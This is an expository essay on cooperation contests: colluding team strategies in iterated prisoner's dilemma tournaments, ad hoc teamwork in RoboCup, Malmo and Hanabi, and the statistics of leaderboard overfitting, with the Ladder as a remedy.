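Rogers and colleagues tested the 15-move version in a simulated noisy tournament against the same 18 strategies. When these played without a team, tit for tat came sixth. The researchers then added a beneficiary and four helpers. The beneficiary came first with 2.568 points a move, while the ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same tournament earned 2.103. Both used essentially the same rule against strangers, so nearly all the difference came from the helpers.

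### What the helpers were worth

Slany and Kienreich give general formulas for such teams, and a simple case shows how they work. Suppose that outsiders earn 3 points a move from one another, and that the beneficiary's rule for playing outsiders is mediocre and earns only 2.5 from them. Let h be the helpers' share of the field, and ignore the few moves spent on signalling. The beneficiary averages

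5h + 2.5(1 − h) = 2.5 + 2.5h,

and an outsider averages

1h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − 2h.

| Helpers' share of the field | Beneficiary | Each outsider | Each helper | Average over the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.75 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Without helpers, the beneficiary finishes behind every outsider. It takes the lead once helpers make up more than a ninth of the field, or 25 of 223 entries. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that about 20 would have been enough. The beneficiary's builder also entered the helpers it needed, whereas the invented agent H depended on a field that happened to suit it.

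Slany and Kienreich could not tell from the results how the 112 programs were organised, but the same arithmetic suggests an answer. A single beneficiary with 111 helpers would have earned about 4 points a move. If there were four separate teams of 28, each defecting on the others, each beneficiary would have earned about 2.5. If matches averaged 200 moves, the actual winner earned 2.6, so the teams probably did little for one another.

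Slany and Kienreich had tried the same idea on a larger scale, submitting a beneficiary with more than 10,000 helpers, but the organisers admitted only one helper. Slany and Kienreich calculated that another 100 helpers would have raised their best beneficiary's score from 96,291 to 196,291, well ahead of the 137,057 that Southampton's winner would then have had. The extra helpers would not have made the beneficiary any better at playing strangers.

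### The 2005 contest and its recalculation

For the 2005 contest, the organisers capped each entrant at 20 programs and added a separate league with one program per entrant. The cap did little to stop groups of cooperating programs from winning, as one might expect from Jennings's estimate. A beneficiary submitted by Slany and Kienreich won the noiseless league with support from its helpers, and Southampton's beneficiary won the noisy one by 5%.

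Nobody can re-run the anniversary tournament from its original programs, because their source code is listed as unavailable in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). But the match-by-match scores from 2005 survive. Since no match affected any other, removing a program's matches shows how the others would have scored without it. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) does this for the noisy league, which had 165 programs, including three teams with 19 helpers each.

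Southampton's beneficiary had won with 433.8 points a match, and Au's own program, DBSz, had come third with 408.0. Au recalculated the scores after removing equal numbers of randomly chosen helpers from the three teams, repeating each calculation 100 times. With nine or more helpers removed from each team, DBSz came first. Its score rose by 3.9 points for each helper removed per team, while the Southampton beneficiary's rose by only 0.33, because the removals took away its own helpers as well as its rivals'. Au had an obvious interest in the result, but the method is just arithmetic on the organisers' scores.

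There is stronger evidence that DBSz generalised. It models its partner's behaviour, and when a move doesn't fit the model, it waits to see whether the change persists before treating it as deliberate. It came third in a field full of hostile helpers. Many years later, a version of it reached the top 15 in Glynatsi and Knight's noiseless tournaments, against different opponents. It missed the top 15 in their noisy tournaments, where error rates often went far above the 10% used in the 2005 contest. It led only in the published results limited to error rates of at most 10%.

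Au had also entered 20 programs, so he checked whether they had been acting as a team. When he removed 18 of them, most other entrants' scores fell, which means his programs had been cooperating with strangers. So submitting many programs is not the problem in itself.

The single-entry league was meant to exclude teams, but its results show how hard teams are to detect. The winner, APavlov, finished 1.2% ahead of Slany and Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat, a forgiving relative of tit for tat. Slany and Kienreich noticed that APavlov had exploited two programs near the bottom of the ranking, and suspected collusion. But OmegaTitForTat had exploited the same two programs without any such arrangement, so they decided that the pattern was most likely an accident.

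They also proved that no general procedure can take any two programs and determine whether one will exploit the other in this way. The theorem depends on programs that might run forever, so it matters less for contests, where an organiser can play a 200-move match and look at the moves. But the organiser can't tell from the moves whether two authors had an agreement. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich entered some of their programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate typing errors in the email, and apparently nobody noticed.

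### Signalling rules without allies

Some programs in the Axelrod-Python library use the same method without belonging to a team. Handshake and CollectiveStrategy cooperate on the first move and defect on the second. They then cooperate with a partner that opened the same way and defect against all others. Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments are a fair test of how such rules do against opponents that don't share their opening, because each strategy appeared at most once and never played itself. Handshake and CollectiveStrategy could still recognise each other if both were entered, but this would give each of them at most one cooperating partner.

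In the noisy tournaments with error rates below 50%, CollectiveStrategy had a median normalised rank of 0.087, where 0 is first place and 1 is last. A program that always defects had 0.089, and CollectiveStrategy behaves almost identically when it has no copies to recognise. Error rates in these tournaments averaged about 25%, high enough that reciprocity fails and constant defection does well. Neither signalling rule reached the top 15 in the standard tournaments, where reciprocity works.

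### Was it cooperation?

Critics objected that the Southampton entries violated the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners cannot communicate. Kendall replied that nothing in the rules forbade the method, and Slany and Kienreich point out that the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies. Southampton therefore did not cheat. The objection about communication is also weaker than it sounds, because tit for tat also conveys information through its moves, and Axelrod counted its clarity as a virtue. The Southampton programs differed because their designers had coordinated them before the contest, which independent entrants could not do.

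Rogers and colleagues compare their teams to kin selection in biology, where animals make sacrifices for relatives they recognise. The comparison fits how the helpers treated one another. In the simulated noisy tournament with four helpers, they took the four places behind the beneficiary, because recognising their teammates let them keep cooperating through accidents that made other programs retaliate.

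Kin selection explains the sacrifice to the beneficiary much less well. A helper that lets itself be exploited gives up the 3 points a move it could get from mutual cooperation, and the beneficiary gains only 2. Under Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for kin selection, the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness must exceed the cost. Even for identical copies, with a relatedness of 1, the gain of 2 is less than the loss of 3. The sacrifice made sense because the contest rewarded the highest individual score.

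One could score whole teams instead. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports that DBS did much better than the 2005 teams when each beneficiary's score was averaged with its helpers' scores. Rogers and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation, where a team of five averaged 2.349 points a move and the best outsider earned 2.218. This is most likely because none of their 18 strategies handled noise as well as DBS.

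Team scores still leave out the harm to outsiders. In the simple case above, a field with 20% helpers averages 2.36 points a move instead of 3, so the beneficiary wins while making the field as a whole worse off. Rogers and colleagues also simulated a tournament in which high scorers multiplied from one round to the next, and a team of five took over in 94% of runs. A population of only helpers would cooperate very well, even with noise, but only because it would contain no strangers.

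## Contests with unfamiliar teammates, 2013 to 2022

The Southampton programs worked well together because one team had written them all. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent has to cooperate with teammates that other people built, without agreeing on roles or signals beforehand, as strangers do in a pick-up game of basketball. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed it as a formal challenge for AI research in 2010, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) counted 464 papers that had used the phrase since.

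In most of these contests teammates share a score, so an entry can't gain at its partner's expense, as the invented agent H did. But a very skilled player can raise the team's score while ignoring its teammates, so a high score is not proof of good teamwork.

### Robots in pick-up football

RoboCup is an annual competition in which robots play football. Each entrant normally programs a whole team. In 2013, the organisers of three leagues instead formed teams for each match from several entrants' players, and did not tell the robots who their teammates were (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014, *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*). The Standard Platform League used real robots, all of the same small humanoid model. The 2D and 3D leagues used simulated players.

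Teammates in such a contest can share conventions by accident. Most entrants in the 2D league had built their players on the same published code, which included ready-made formations for 11 players. The organisers cut the teams to seven players so that nobody could rely on those formations.

Each player's score for a match was its team's goal difference, and the simulation leagues ranked entries by their average score. The nine 2D entrants played only seven matches in total. MacAlpine and colleagues later re-ran the contest with the entrants' released programs, playing 4,200 games that covered all 840 possible line-ups. AUTMasterminds, which had finished last at the event, came third in the re-run. When MacAlpine and colleagues also re-ran the 3D contest, over 630 games, the original winner, BoldHearts, fell to fourth, and the researchers' own team, UT Austin Villa, rose from joint seventh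 to second.

Luck alone can explain such swings. The standard errors from the 2D re-run imply that an entry's goal difference typically varied by nearly eight goals from game to game. A five-game average would then have a standard error of about 3.5 goals, and the original averages ranged only from −2.8 to 2.4.

According to Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, the 3D organisers found in 2014 that goal differences settled down after about half of the possible line-ups had played. With ten entrants and five on each side, that means about 63 of 126 line-ups. The Standard Platform League had 25 robots that year, enough for more than 400 million line-ups, but time for only 15 matches. Half is unlikely to be necessary with that many line-ups, but 15 matches are too few on any reasonable estimate.

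The league therefore added human judges, who marked each robot's teamwork. The judges' ranking correlated with the ranking by goal difference at 0.83 in 2013 and 0.36 in 2014. In 2015, when match results replaced goal difference, the correlation was 0.51. Judges may have noticed good teamwork that the results didn't reflect, but many had little time to learn the criteria, and Genter and colleagues call their marks a loose approximation of a robot's ability as a teammate.

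### Drop-in rank and main-competition rank

The same entrants also played in the main competition with their own full teams, so one can compare their ranks in the two contests. Genter and colleagues calculated the correlations for the real robots. The correlations for the simulation leagues are calculated from the ranks that MacAlpine and colleagues list, with the drop-in ranks taken from the re-runs.

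| Contest | Correlation between drop-in and main ranks |
|---|---|
| Real robots, 2013 (6 entrants) | 0.73 |
| 2D simulation, 2013 (9 entrants) | 0.02 |
| 3D simulation, 2013 (10 entrants) | 0.58 |
| Real robots, 2014 | 0.30 |
| Real robots, 2015 | 0.36 |

Results in the main competition and the drop-in contest were strongly correlated only in the smallest contest. The Australian team rUNSWift won the main competition for real robots in both 2014 and 2015 and came ninth in the drop-in contest both times. Luck must have weakened the later correlations because there were so few drop-in matches, but it can't explain the most striking case, WrightEagle in the 2D league. WrightEagle won the main competition and beat UT Austin Villa by an average of 6.5 goals over 1,000 further games. It came last in the 4,200 drop-in games, losing by an average of 6.2 goals. Without WrightEagle, the 2D correlation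 would be 0.45.

WrightEagle was very strong in self-play but failed with unfamiliar teammates in 2013. The cause is unknown because nobody collected the entrants' strategies that year. Its players may have relied on teammates moving as WrightEagle's own players would have.

The German team NimbRo won both the tournament and the drop-in games in RoboCup's TeenSize class in 2017 (*Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo*, 2018) and in its AdultSize class in 2019 (Rodriguez, Farazi and colleagues, *RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo*, 2019). These wins could reflect better walking and kicking as easily as better cooperation.

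### Separating teamwork from skill

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to take skill out of the score. They first had each entry play as a full team of copies against full teams of every other entry. Let d(a, b) be the average number of goals by which a's team beats b's. In a drop-in game, a is only one of K entries on its side, so its skill should raise the team's expected goal difference by much less. With N entries in all, averaging over every possible line-up gives

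skill(a) = [sum of d(a, b) over all other entries b] / [K(N − 1)].

The teamwork score is whatever remains of the entry's actual result:

teamwork(a) = average goal difference in drop-in games − skill(a).

To check this, MacAlpine and Stone made five players that differed only in walking speed, then made a second version of each that ran for the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer. The fastest of these bad teammates had a better average goal difference than three of the five good ones, but the teamwork score still ranked all five good teammates above all five bad ones.

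The method became inaccurate when the speeds varied more. Very slow players got inflated teamwork scores, probably because faster teammates reached the ball first and the slow ones did less harm than the formula predicted. MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference players with different speeds but identical teamwork, and shifting the scores so that every reference player got zero.

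They then applied the corrected measure to the ten programs released after the 2015 3D contest. UT Austin Villa scored 0.375, FCPortugal 0.145 and magmaOffenburg 0.054. The other seven scored below zero, including FUT-K, which had the second-highest skill of the ten. These results call for some caution because MacAlpine and Stone built the measure, the reference players and the entry that came first. But they also observed that most of the low scorers got in their teammates' way when going for the ball, whereas UT Austin Villa's players deliberately avoided collisions.

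The entries' ranks by skill had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranks by average goal difference in these drop-in games. Ordinary drop-in rankings in this league therefore mostly reflected how well the robots played football.

### What the best drop-in robots did

In the Standard Platform League, B-Human won the first two drop-in contests and came second in the third. Robots could send their teammates standard messages with their own position and the ball's, but many misjudged where they were and sent wrong information. B-Human's robots compared each teammate's reports of the ball with what they saw themselves. If several reports matched within a short time, they treated that teammate as reliable and took its position and intentions into account. Checking reports this way is a general skill because it requires no advance knowledge of who the teammates are.

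Other successful methods suited only weak teammates. When MacAlpine and colleagues had their 3D player dribble and never kick, its average goal difference in drop-in games rose from 0.78 to 1.37, presumably because a kick was likely to send the ball to a less capable teammate.

In 2014 and 2015, the top five robots from the drop-in contest formed an "All Star" team and played an exhibition match against rUNSWift, the main competition's champion. They lost 4–2 in 2014, which was respectable against a team that had conceded one goal in seven matches. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of them kept going for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had been programmed to be wary of teammates and could not adjust to capable ones. One match is little evidence, but the explanation fits the other results. Four of the five had also played in the drop-in contest at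 the 2015 German Open, so they had practised with a similar field of robots.

The scoring rule also affected behaviour. In 2014 some entrants kept their robots out of goal because they thought a goalkeeper would have fewer chances to earn marks from the judges. A team needs a goalkeeper, so in this case an entry's interests differed from those of its teammates. More robots played in goal in 2015, after the organisers changed the marking.

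RoboCup's humanoid robots have since become much better at football, and *B-Human '26* (2026) describes team behaviour that carried over to the first humanoid matches with 11 players a side.

### The Malmo challenge and its two known partners

In 2017 Microsoft ran a contest on Project Malmo, a research platform built on the game Minecraft. Microsoft's *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* describes the task as an extension of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or something smaller alone. In the contest, an entry and a partner chased a pig around a fenced grid. If they trapped it, each received 25 points. Either could instead end the game by walking to an exit for 5 points. Each step cost the entry a point, and a game lasted at most 25 steps.

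An entry therefore had to judge whether its partner would help. Suppose the exit is three steps away and trapping the pig takes eight. Leaving earns 5 − 3 = 2 points. If the partner helps with probability q, and the entry gives up after eight steps without help, chasing earns 25q − 8 points on average, which is better than leaving when q is above 0.4.

The organisers supplied one of two types of partner. With probability 0.75, the partner was Focused and always took the shortest path towards the pig. Otherwise it was Random and chose among moving forward, turning left and turning right with equal probability. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2018) give these probabilities in *HogRider*, their paper on the entry with which they beat 80 other teams.

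HogRider began each game by assigning a probability of 0.75 to its partner being Focused, and revised it after every move using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. But the simulator reported the partner's moves wrongly about a quarter of the time. If HogRider had treated every report as correct, a single report of a move that a Focused partner would never make would have reduced that probability to zero.

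Xiong and colleagues therefore built the errors into the rule. Let u be the probability of a wrong report. The weight that a reported move m gives to a partner type T is

(1 − u) × P(m if the partner is T) + u × P(m if the report is wrong).

If a wrong report is equally likely to show any of the three moves, then after the same impossible-looking move the weight for Focused is 0.25/3 = 0.083 and the weight for Random is 0.333. The belief in Focused falls from 0.75 to 0.43, and later moves can restore it. HogRider also prevented any one report from moving a belief below half or above twice its previous value.

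Plain updating identified the partner's type correctly 67% of the time, which is worse than always guessing Focused. Allowing for errors raised the figure to 75%, still no better than that guess, and adding the limit raised it to 94%. HogRider had learned a separate policy for each type, starting from hand-written estimates of each action's value, and chose between them based on its belief about the partner's type. It averaged 2.75 points a step, compared with 2.44 for the runner-up and 2.15 for ten doctoral students who played the game.

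HogRider's skill is partly general. If the organisers had made half of the partners Random, HogRider would have started with the wrong probabilities for the two types but could still have corrected them during the game. A third type of partner would have been a more serious problem. Because the two probabilities always add up to one, HogRider would have had to treat any new type, such as a partner that headed straight for the exit, as either Focused or Random, and it had no policy for such a partner. Xiong and colleagues leave partners of unknown types to future work.

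The contest also left out much of what makes a stag hunt difficult, because neither type of partner responded to what the entry did. A Focused partner kept chasing the pig however often the entry deserted it, and no entry could gain or lose a partner's trust. Pairing two copies of HogRider, each trying to work out whether the other was Focused or Random, would have been a harder test, but Xiong and colleagues report no such games.

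More recent training methods don't rely on a fixed list of partners. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) alternated between improving an agent and generating teammates that exposed its weaknesses. In several two-player games, their agents did significantly better with unseen teammates than agents trained with earlier methods.

### Hanabi and private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours with cards numbered 1 to 5. The group tries to play the cards of each colour in order and scores a point for each card played correctly, up to 25. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The group loses one of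 its three lives when someone plays a wrong card, and the game ends when all three are gone.

Hints are scarce, so players do better if a hint means more than its literal content. In *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, Goodman (2019) describes a convention called "playable now", in which a hint that picks out a single card means its owner should play it. Players who share this convention don't need a second hint. A player who follows it with a stranger can play the card by mistake, since the stranger may have hinted at it for another reason, such as to stop the player from discarding it.

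Hat-guessing, named after a family of logic puzzles, takes this much further. The players agree on a way to turn any hand into a number that stands for the best action, such as "play your second card" or "discard your first". With four cards in a hand there are eight such actions, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the other four players' hands have the values 3, 6, 1 and 4. The player giving the hint adds them up to get 14, divides by 8 to get a remainder of 6, and gives the hint that stands for 6 in a table agreed in advance. The player whose hand has the value 1 can see the 3, 6 and 4, which add up to 13 and leave a remainder of 5. Since 6 − 5 = 1, that player now knows what to do, and the other three can work out their own actions from the same hint.

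Goodman lists two hat-guessing programs that average 24.7 and 24.9 out of 25 in five-player self-play. A partner who doesn't know the table these programs use to interpret hints might take a hint to mean only "these two cards are red", and the program that gave it would misread every hint the partner gave back.

Learning agents can develop private conventions that nobody designed. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) cites a neural-network agent from 2019 that scored over 20 points in self-play and close to zero with copies trained separately by the same method. The researchers who trained it gave a group no points once it had lost its lives, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. Hu, Lerer and colleagues later reduced the problem by randomly relabelling the colours for each player during training, so that no convention could depend on a particular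 colour.

### The 2018 Hanabi contest

*The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describes a contest held that year in which each entry played 1,000 games on a mirror track and 7,000 on a mixed track. On the mirror track, it played with copies of itself. On the mixed track, its teammates in each game were all copies of one of seven partner programs, which the organisers kept secret. A group that lost all its lives kept the points it had.

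| Entry | Mirror track | Mixed track |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | 20.57 | 13.24 |
| NYUGameLab | 17.52 | 12.85 |
| Random play | 1.27 | 5.12 |

The two serious entries finished in the same order on both tracks, but two entries are too few to show much. Goodman also used different versions of the program for the two tracks. The winner's lead fell from 3.05 points on the mirror track to 0.39 on the mixed track. Nobody entered a hat-guessing program, which could have come first on the mirror track and near the bottom on the mixed one.

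Random play did much better on the mixed track because competent partners raised its score. It scored 1.79 in two-player games and 7.45 in five-player games, where it had four partners to compensate for its play. As in the robot contests, an entry's score depended heavily on its teammates' ability.

The hidden test partners were also partly predictable, because five of the seven came from earlier publications. The NYUGameLab team evolved its entry by repeatedly altering lists of simple rules and keeping those that scored well. Canaan, Shen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* that for the mixed track they used the partners from the organisers' previous experiments, because they expected, correctly, that the secret ones would be similar.

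Goodman's entry worked more like HogRider. It kept a probability for each of ten possible partner policies, eight of them taken from the organisers' earlier work. A small neural network trained on 1,000 simulated games estimated how likely each policy was to make a given move, and the program used these estimates to update its probabilities after every move. It then searched for a good action while predicting its partners' moves. Goodman gave almost all of the initial probability to a skilled partner that followed the "playable now" convention. One move could shift the odds by a factor of at most a million, so the program needed at least three moves to abandon this assumption. Goodman found that starting with this optimistic assumption improved scores even with a varied set of partners.

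The scores by partner give some idea of whether recognising familiar policies won the contest.

| Partner | On Goodman's list? | Goodman | NYUGameLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | yes | 18.09 | 17.57 |
| VDB-paper | yes | 17.54 | 17.10 |
| IGGI | yes | 17.15 | 17.20 |
| Flawed | yes | 3.48 | 3.31 |
| Internal | no | 13.10 | 13.72 |
| Evolved | no | 18.71 | 18.06 |
| Handcrafted | no | 4.61 | 3.01 |

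Goodman's average lead was 0.27 points with the four partners on the list and 0.54 with the three others. If the entry had won by identifying programs it already knew, its lead should have been larger with the four on the list. But more than half of its total lead came from Handcrafted, a deliberately extreme program that also plays badly with its own copies. Walton-Rivers and colleagues concluded that modelling the partner did not seem to have helped much. Since Goodman's program also searched ahead and NYUGameLab's did not, the results can't separate the effect of modelling the partner from the effect of searching ahead.

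Low mixed scores don't necessarily mean that an entry coordinated badly. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) reports that Piers scores 17.31 with copies of itself. In a different set of games, it scored 18.09 with Goodman's entry, which therefore seems to have been at least as good a teammate for Piers as another Piers. All seven partners followed lists of rules and never adapted, and most were fairly conventional. Goodman's entry generalised to other programs of that sort, but the contest didn't test it with a partner that was also trying to work out whom it was playing with.

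In 2019 the organisers allowed more time for each move and added a track in which entries could learn about the same partners over many games. Goodman won again. Researchers have since built Hanabi partners that imitate human players and so use conventions that no contest organiser wrote.

### Unfamiliar opponents in Neural MMO

The 2022 contest on Neural MMO, a simulated online survival game, tested robustness to unfamiliar opponents rather than unfamiliar teammates. Each entrant supplied a whole team, so its members could rely on private conventions. A new opponent might outfight such a team or find a weakness in its plans, but would not disrupt the signals between its members. WrightEagle's record in the 2D league shows that this kind of success can be poor evidence of how well agents play with strangers.

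## How repeated submissions overfit a leaderboard

In the 2018 Hanabi contest, entrants had to guess who the secret partners would be. Guessing is much easier in a contest that accepts repeated submissions and reports a score for each. Every score depends on the hidden test, so a team can learn about the test from its scores.

Suppose the hidden partners are like the crowd that the invented agents H and R played, in which a share p always cooperates and the rest play tit for tat. A team submits a program that always defects and, like H, scores about 1 + 4p points a round. If the leaderboard shows 3.4, p must be about 0.6, and the team learns that always defecting against this crowd scores more than the 3 points a round that tit for tat would.

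That knowledge may not apply to new partners. For example, a test might have only ten partners, six of which happen to be unconditional cooperators, when only three in ten of the pool they were drawn from are. If the team fits its next entry to this chance excess of cooperators, the entry will do worse when the organisers draw new partners.

### Entries finished before anyone sees a score

To see how far off a score can be when nobody has fitted anything, suppose that k teams finish their entries before seeing any scores. The test has n items, drawn independently from one source, and each entry scores between 0 and 1 on each item. An entry's true score is the average it would get over an endless supply of such items.

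Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one entry's average is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k entries is off by that much is at most k times as large, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the combined limit as 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small failure rate d and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

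With probability at least 1 − d, no entry's score is off by more than ε. The table gives ε for d = 0.05. In a cooperation contest, the items are scenarios, and the middle row, with 12 or 51 of them, is on the scale of the 2023 Melting Pot contest.

| Entries | 12 scenarios | 51 scenarios | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| 69 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| 690 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.023 |

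Ten times as many entries would make little difference, because the number of entries, k, is inside a logarithm. The number of scenarios matters much more. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 for 69 entries would take nearly 1,600 scenarios.

The bound allows for the worst case, in which scores are either 0 or 1, but real scores usually vary less. If an entry's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one scenario to the next, a normal approximation for the same 69 entries gives an error of about 0.09 with 51 scenarios and 0.20 with 12. Both errors are still larger than the gaps between the leading entries if those gaps are a few hundredths.

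### Entries that depend on earlier scores

The calculation fails once a team designs an entry in response to earlier scores, because the entry then depends on the particular items in the test. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst case for a test with yes-or-no answers. Someone who sees the accuracy of k successive submissions on n items can construct one whose score is too high by √(k/n), up to a constant factor, so k is no longer inside a logarithm. For 69 submissions, √(k/n) is 0.08 with 10,000 items, 1.16 with 51 and 2.4 with 12. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the last two values give no guarantee.

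Blum and Hardt describe an attack that overfits a leaderboard. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that get at least half the questions right, and combines them into a final list by majority vote on each question. The surviving lists agree with the hidden answers very slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the final list should get about 61% right. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

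Cooperation contests take agents rather than lists of answers, but an agent that can tell scenarios apart can overfit in a similar way. Suppose an entry identifies each of 12 hidden scenarios by the partners' opening moves and then either cooperates or exploits, which gives 4,096 ways to assign the two behaviours. The team can submit an entry that cooperates everywhere, then 12 others that each exploit in a single scenario, and combine the changes that raised the average score. If the scores contain little noise, these 13 submissions are enough to find the best of the 4,096 assignments, though that assignment may be useless in a new scenario.

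### Scenarios and episodes

Organisers can run each scenario many times, and each run is an episode. More episodes make the scores more repeatable, but they don't increase n in the formulas above. An entry's score is meant to indicate how it would do in other scenarios, and a thousand episodes with the same partners still sample only one scenario.

Let σ be the standard deviation of an entry's true score from scenario to scenario, and τ the standard deviation from episode to episode within a scenario. With n scenarios and m episodes in each, the standard error of the average is

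√(σ²/n + τ²/(nm)).

Running more episodes per scenario shrinks only the second term. With σ = 0.2, τ = 0.3 and 12 scenarios, the standard error is 0.104 with one episode per scenario, 0.061 with 20, and 0.058 with 1,000, which is the minimum to three decimal places. A test with 51 scenarios and one episode in each has a standard error of 0.050, so its 51 episodes give a more precise estimate than 12,000 episodes spread over 12 scenarios.

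Even this makes most contests look better than they are, because it assumes the scenarios are independent draws. Organisers usually choose scenarios by hand, and several may share a game world or a partner program. If one partner appears in half of the scenarios, an entry that happens to work well with that partner scores higher in all of them.

### Keeping the best of three

A team can also inflate its score without learning anything, by submitting several entries and keeping the best. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* shows that the highest of three scores drawn independently from the same normal distribution is expected to be 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the mean. If each score has a standard error of 0.058, the best of three equally good entries will score about 0.05 too high on average.

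Entries that face the same scenarios tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gain falls to about 0.60 standard deviations. The scores of three copies of one agent would differ only through luck within episodes, and in that case running more episodes does help.

The effect is large enough to matter on real leaderboards. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score on the programming benchmark. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that luck had added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the first-place score. They checked the method by picking leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction for luck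 and 0.73 after it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy for repeated submissions is to publish less. Before the contest, the organiser chooses a step size η, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Score it on the hidden test without showing the result to anyone.
2. If the result beats the team's published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
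3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose η is 0.05 and a team's published best is 0.60. Submissions that score 0.20 and 0.63 both leave the leaderboard at 0.60, while one that scores 0.68 moves it to 0.70. An attacker using the majority-vote method needs to know which random lists did slightly better than average, and the Ladder hides this.

The proof relies on counting the sequences of feedback a team could see. There are relatively few, because a published score can improve only about 1/η times. One can therefore list every entry the team might submit after each sequence and apply the bound for entries fixed in advance to the whole list. With a suitable η, the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is now the number of submissions, so it grows very slowly with k. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version whose error shrinks somewhat faster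 as the test grows.

Blum and Hardt also wrote a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. A submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Their attack biased this version's scores only slightly. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on predicting the quality of photographs, the rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants.

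The Ladder is much less useful for a small test. For 69 submissions, again leaving out the constant, its error is of order 0.54 with 51 scenarios and 0.82 with 12. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. A team with several accounts can also collect more feedback than the rules are meant to allow, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required test size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser with 12 scenarios would do better to limit submissions strictly and keep some scenarios for a single final test.

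### Kaggle and ImageNet

All these bounds describe the worst case. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, provides evidence of what usually happens. Contest organisers typically split the hidden test at random into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. If entrants overfit the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

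In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of overfitting. The two scores agreed closely even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. In some contests, they differed among the top tenth of submissions, which teams had probably tuned the most, but usually by less than one percentage point.

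The exceptions are more relevant to cooperation contests. Of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test randomly. Three others had a public or private part with only 90, 100 or 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Taking many recordings from a few people creates the same problem as running many episodes in a few scenarios. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these five as cases of overfitting through repeated submission, since small tests also give noisy scores. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

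Overfitting sometimes happens on an ordinary leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished eighth on the private leaderboard, a noticeable but modest drop.

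In the ImageNet study, Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that researchers had probably tuned on even more heavily. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, with the smallest drops among the best models. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, which is the opposite of what overfitting should produce. For ImageNet, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new pictures, which supports their view that the new test was harder.

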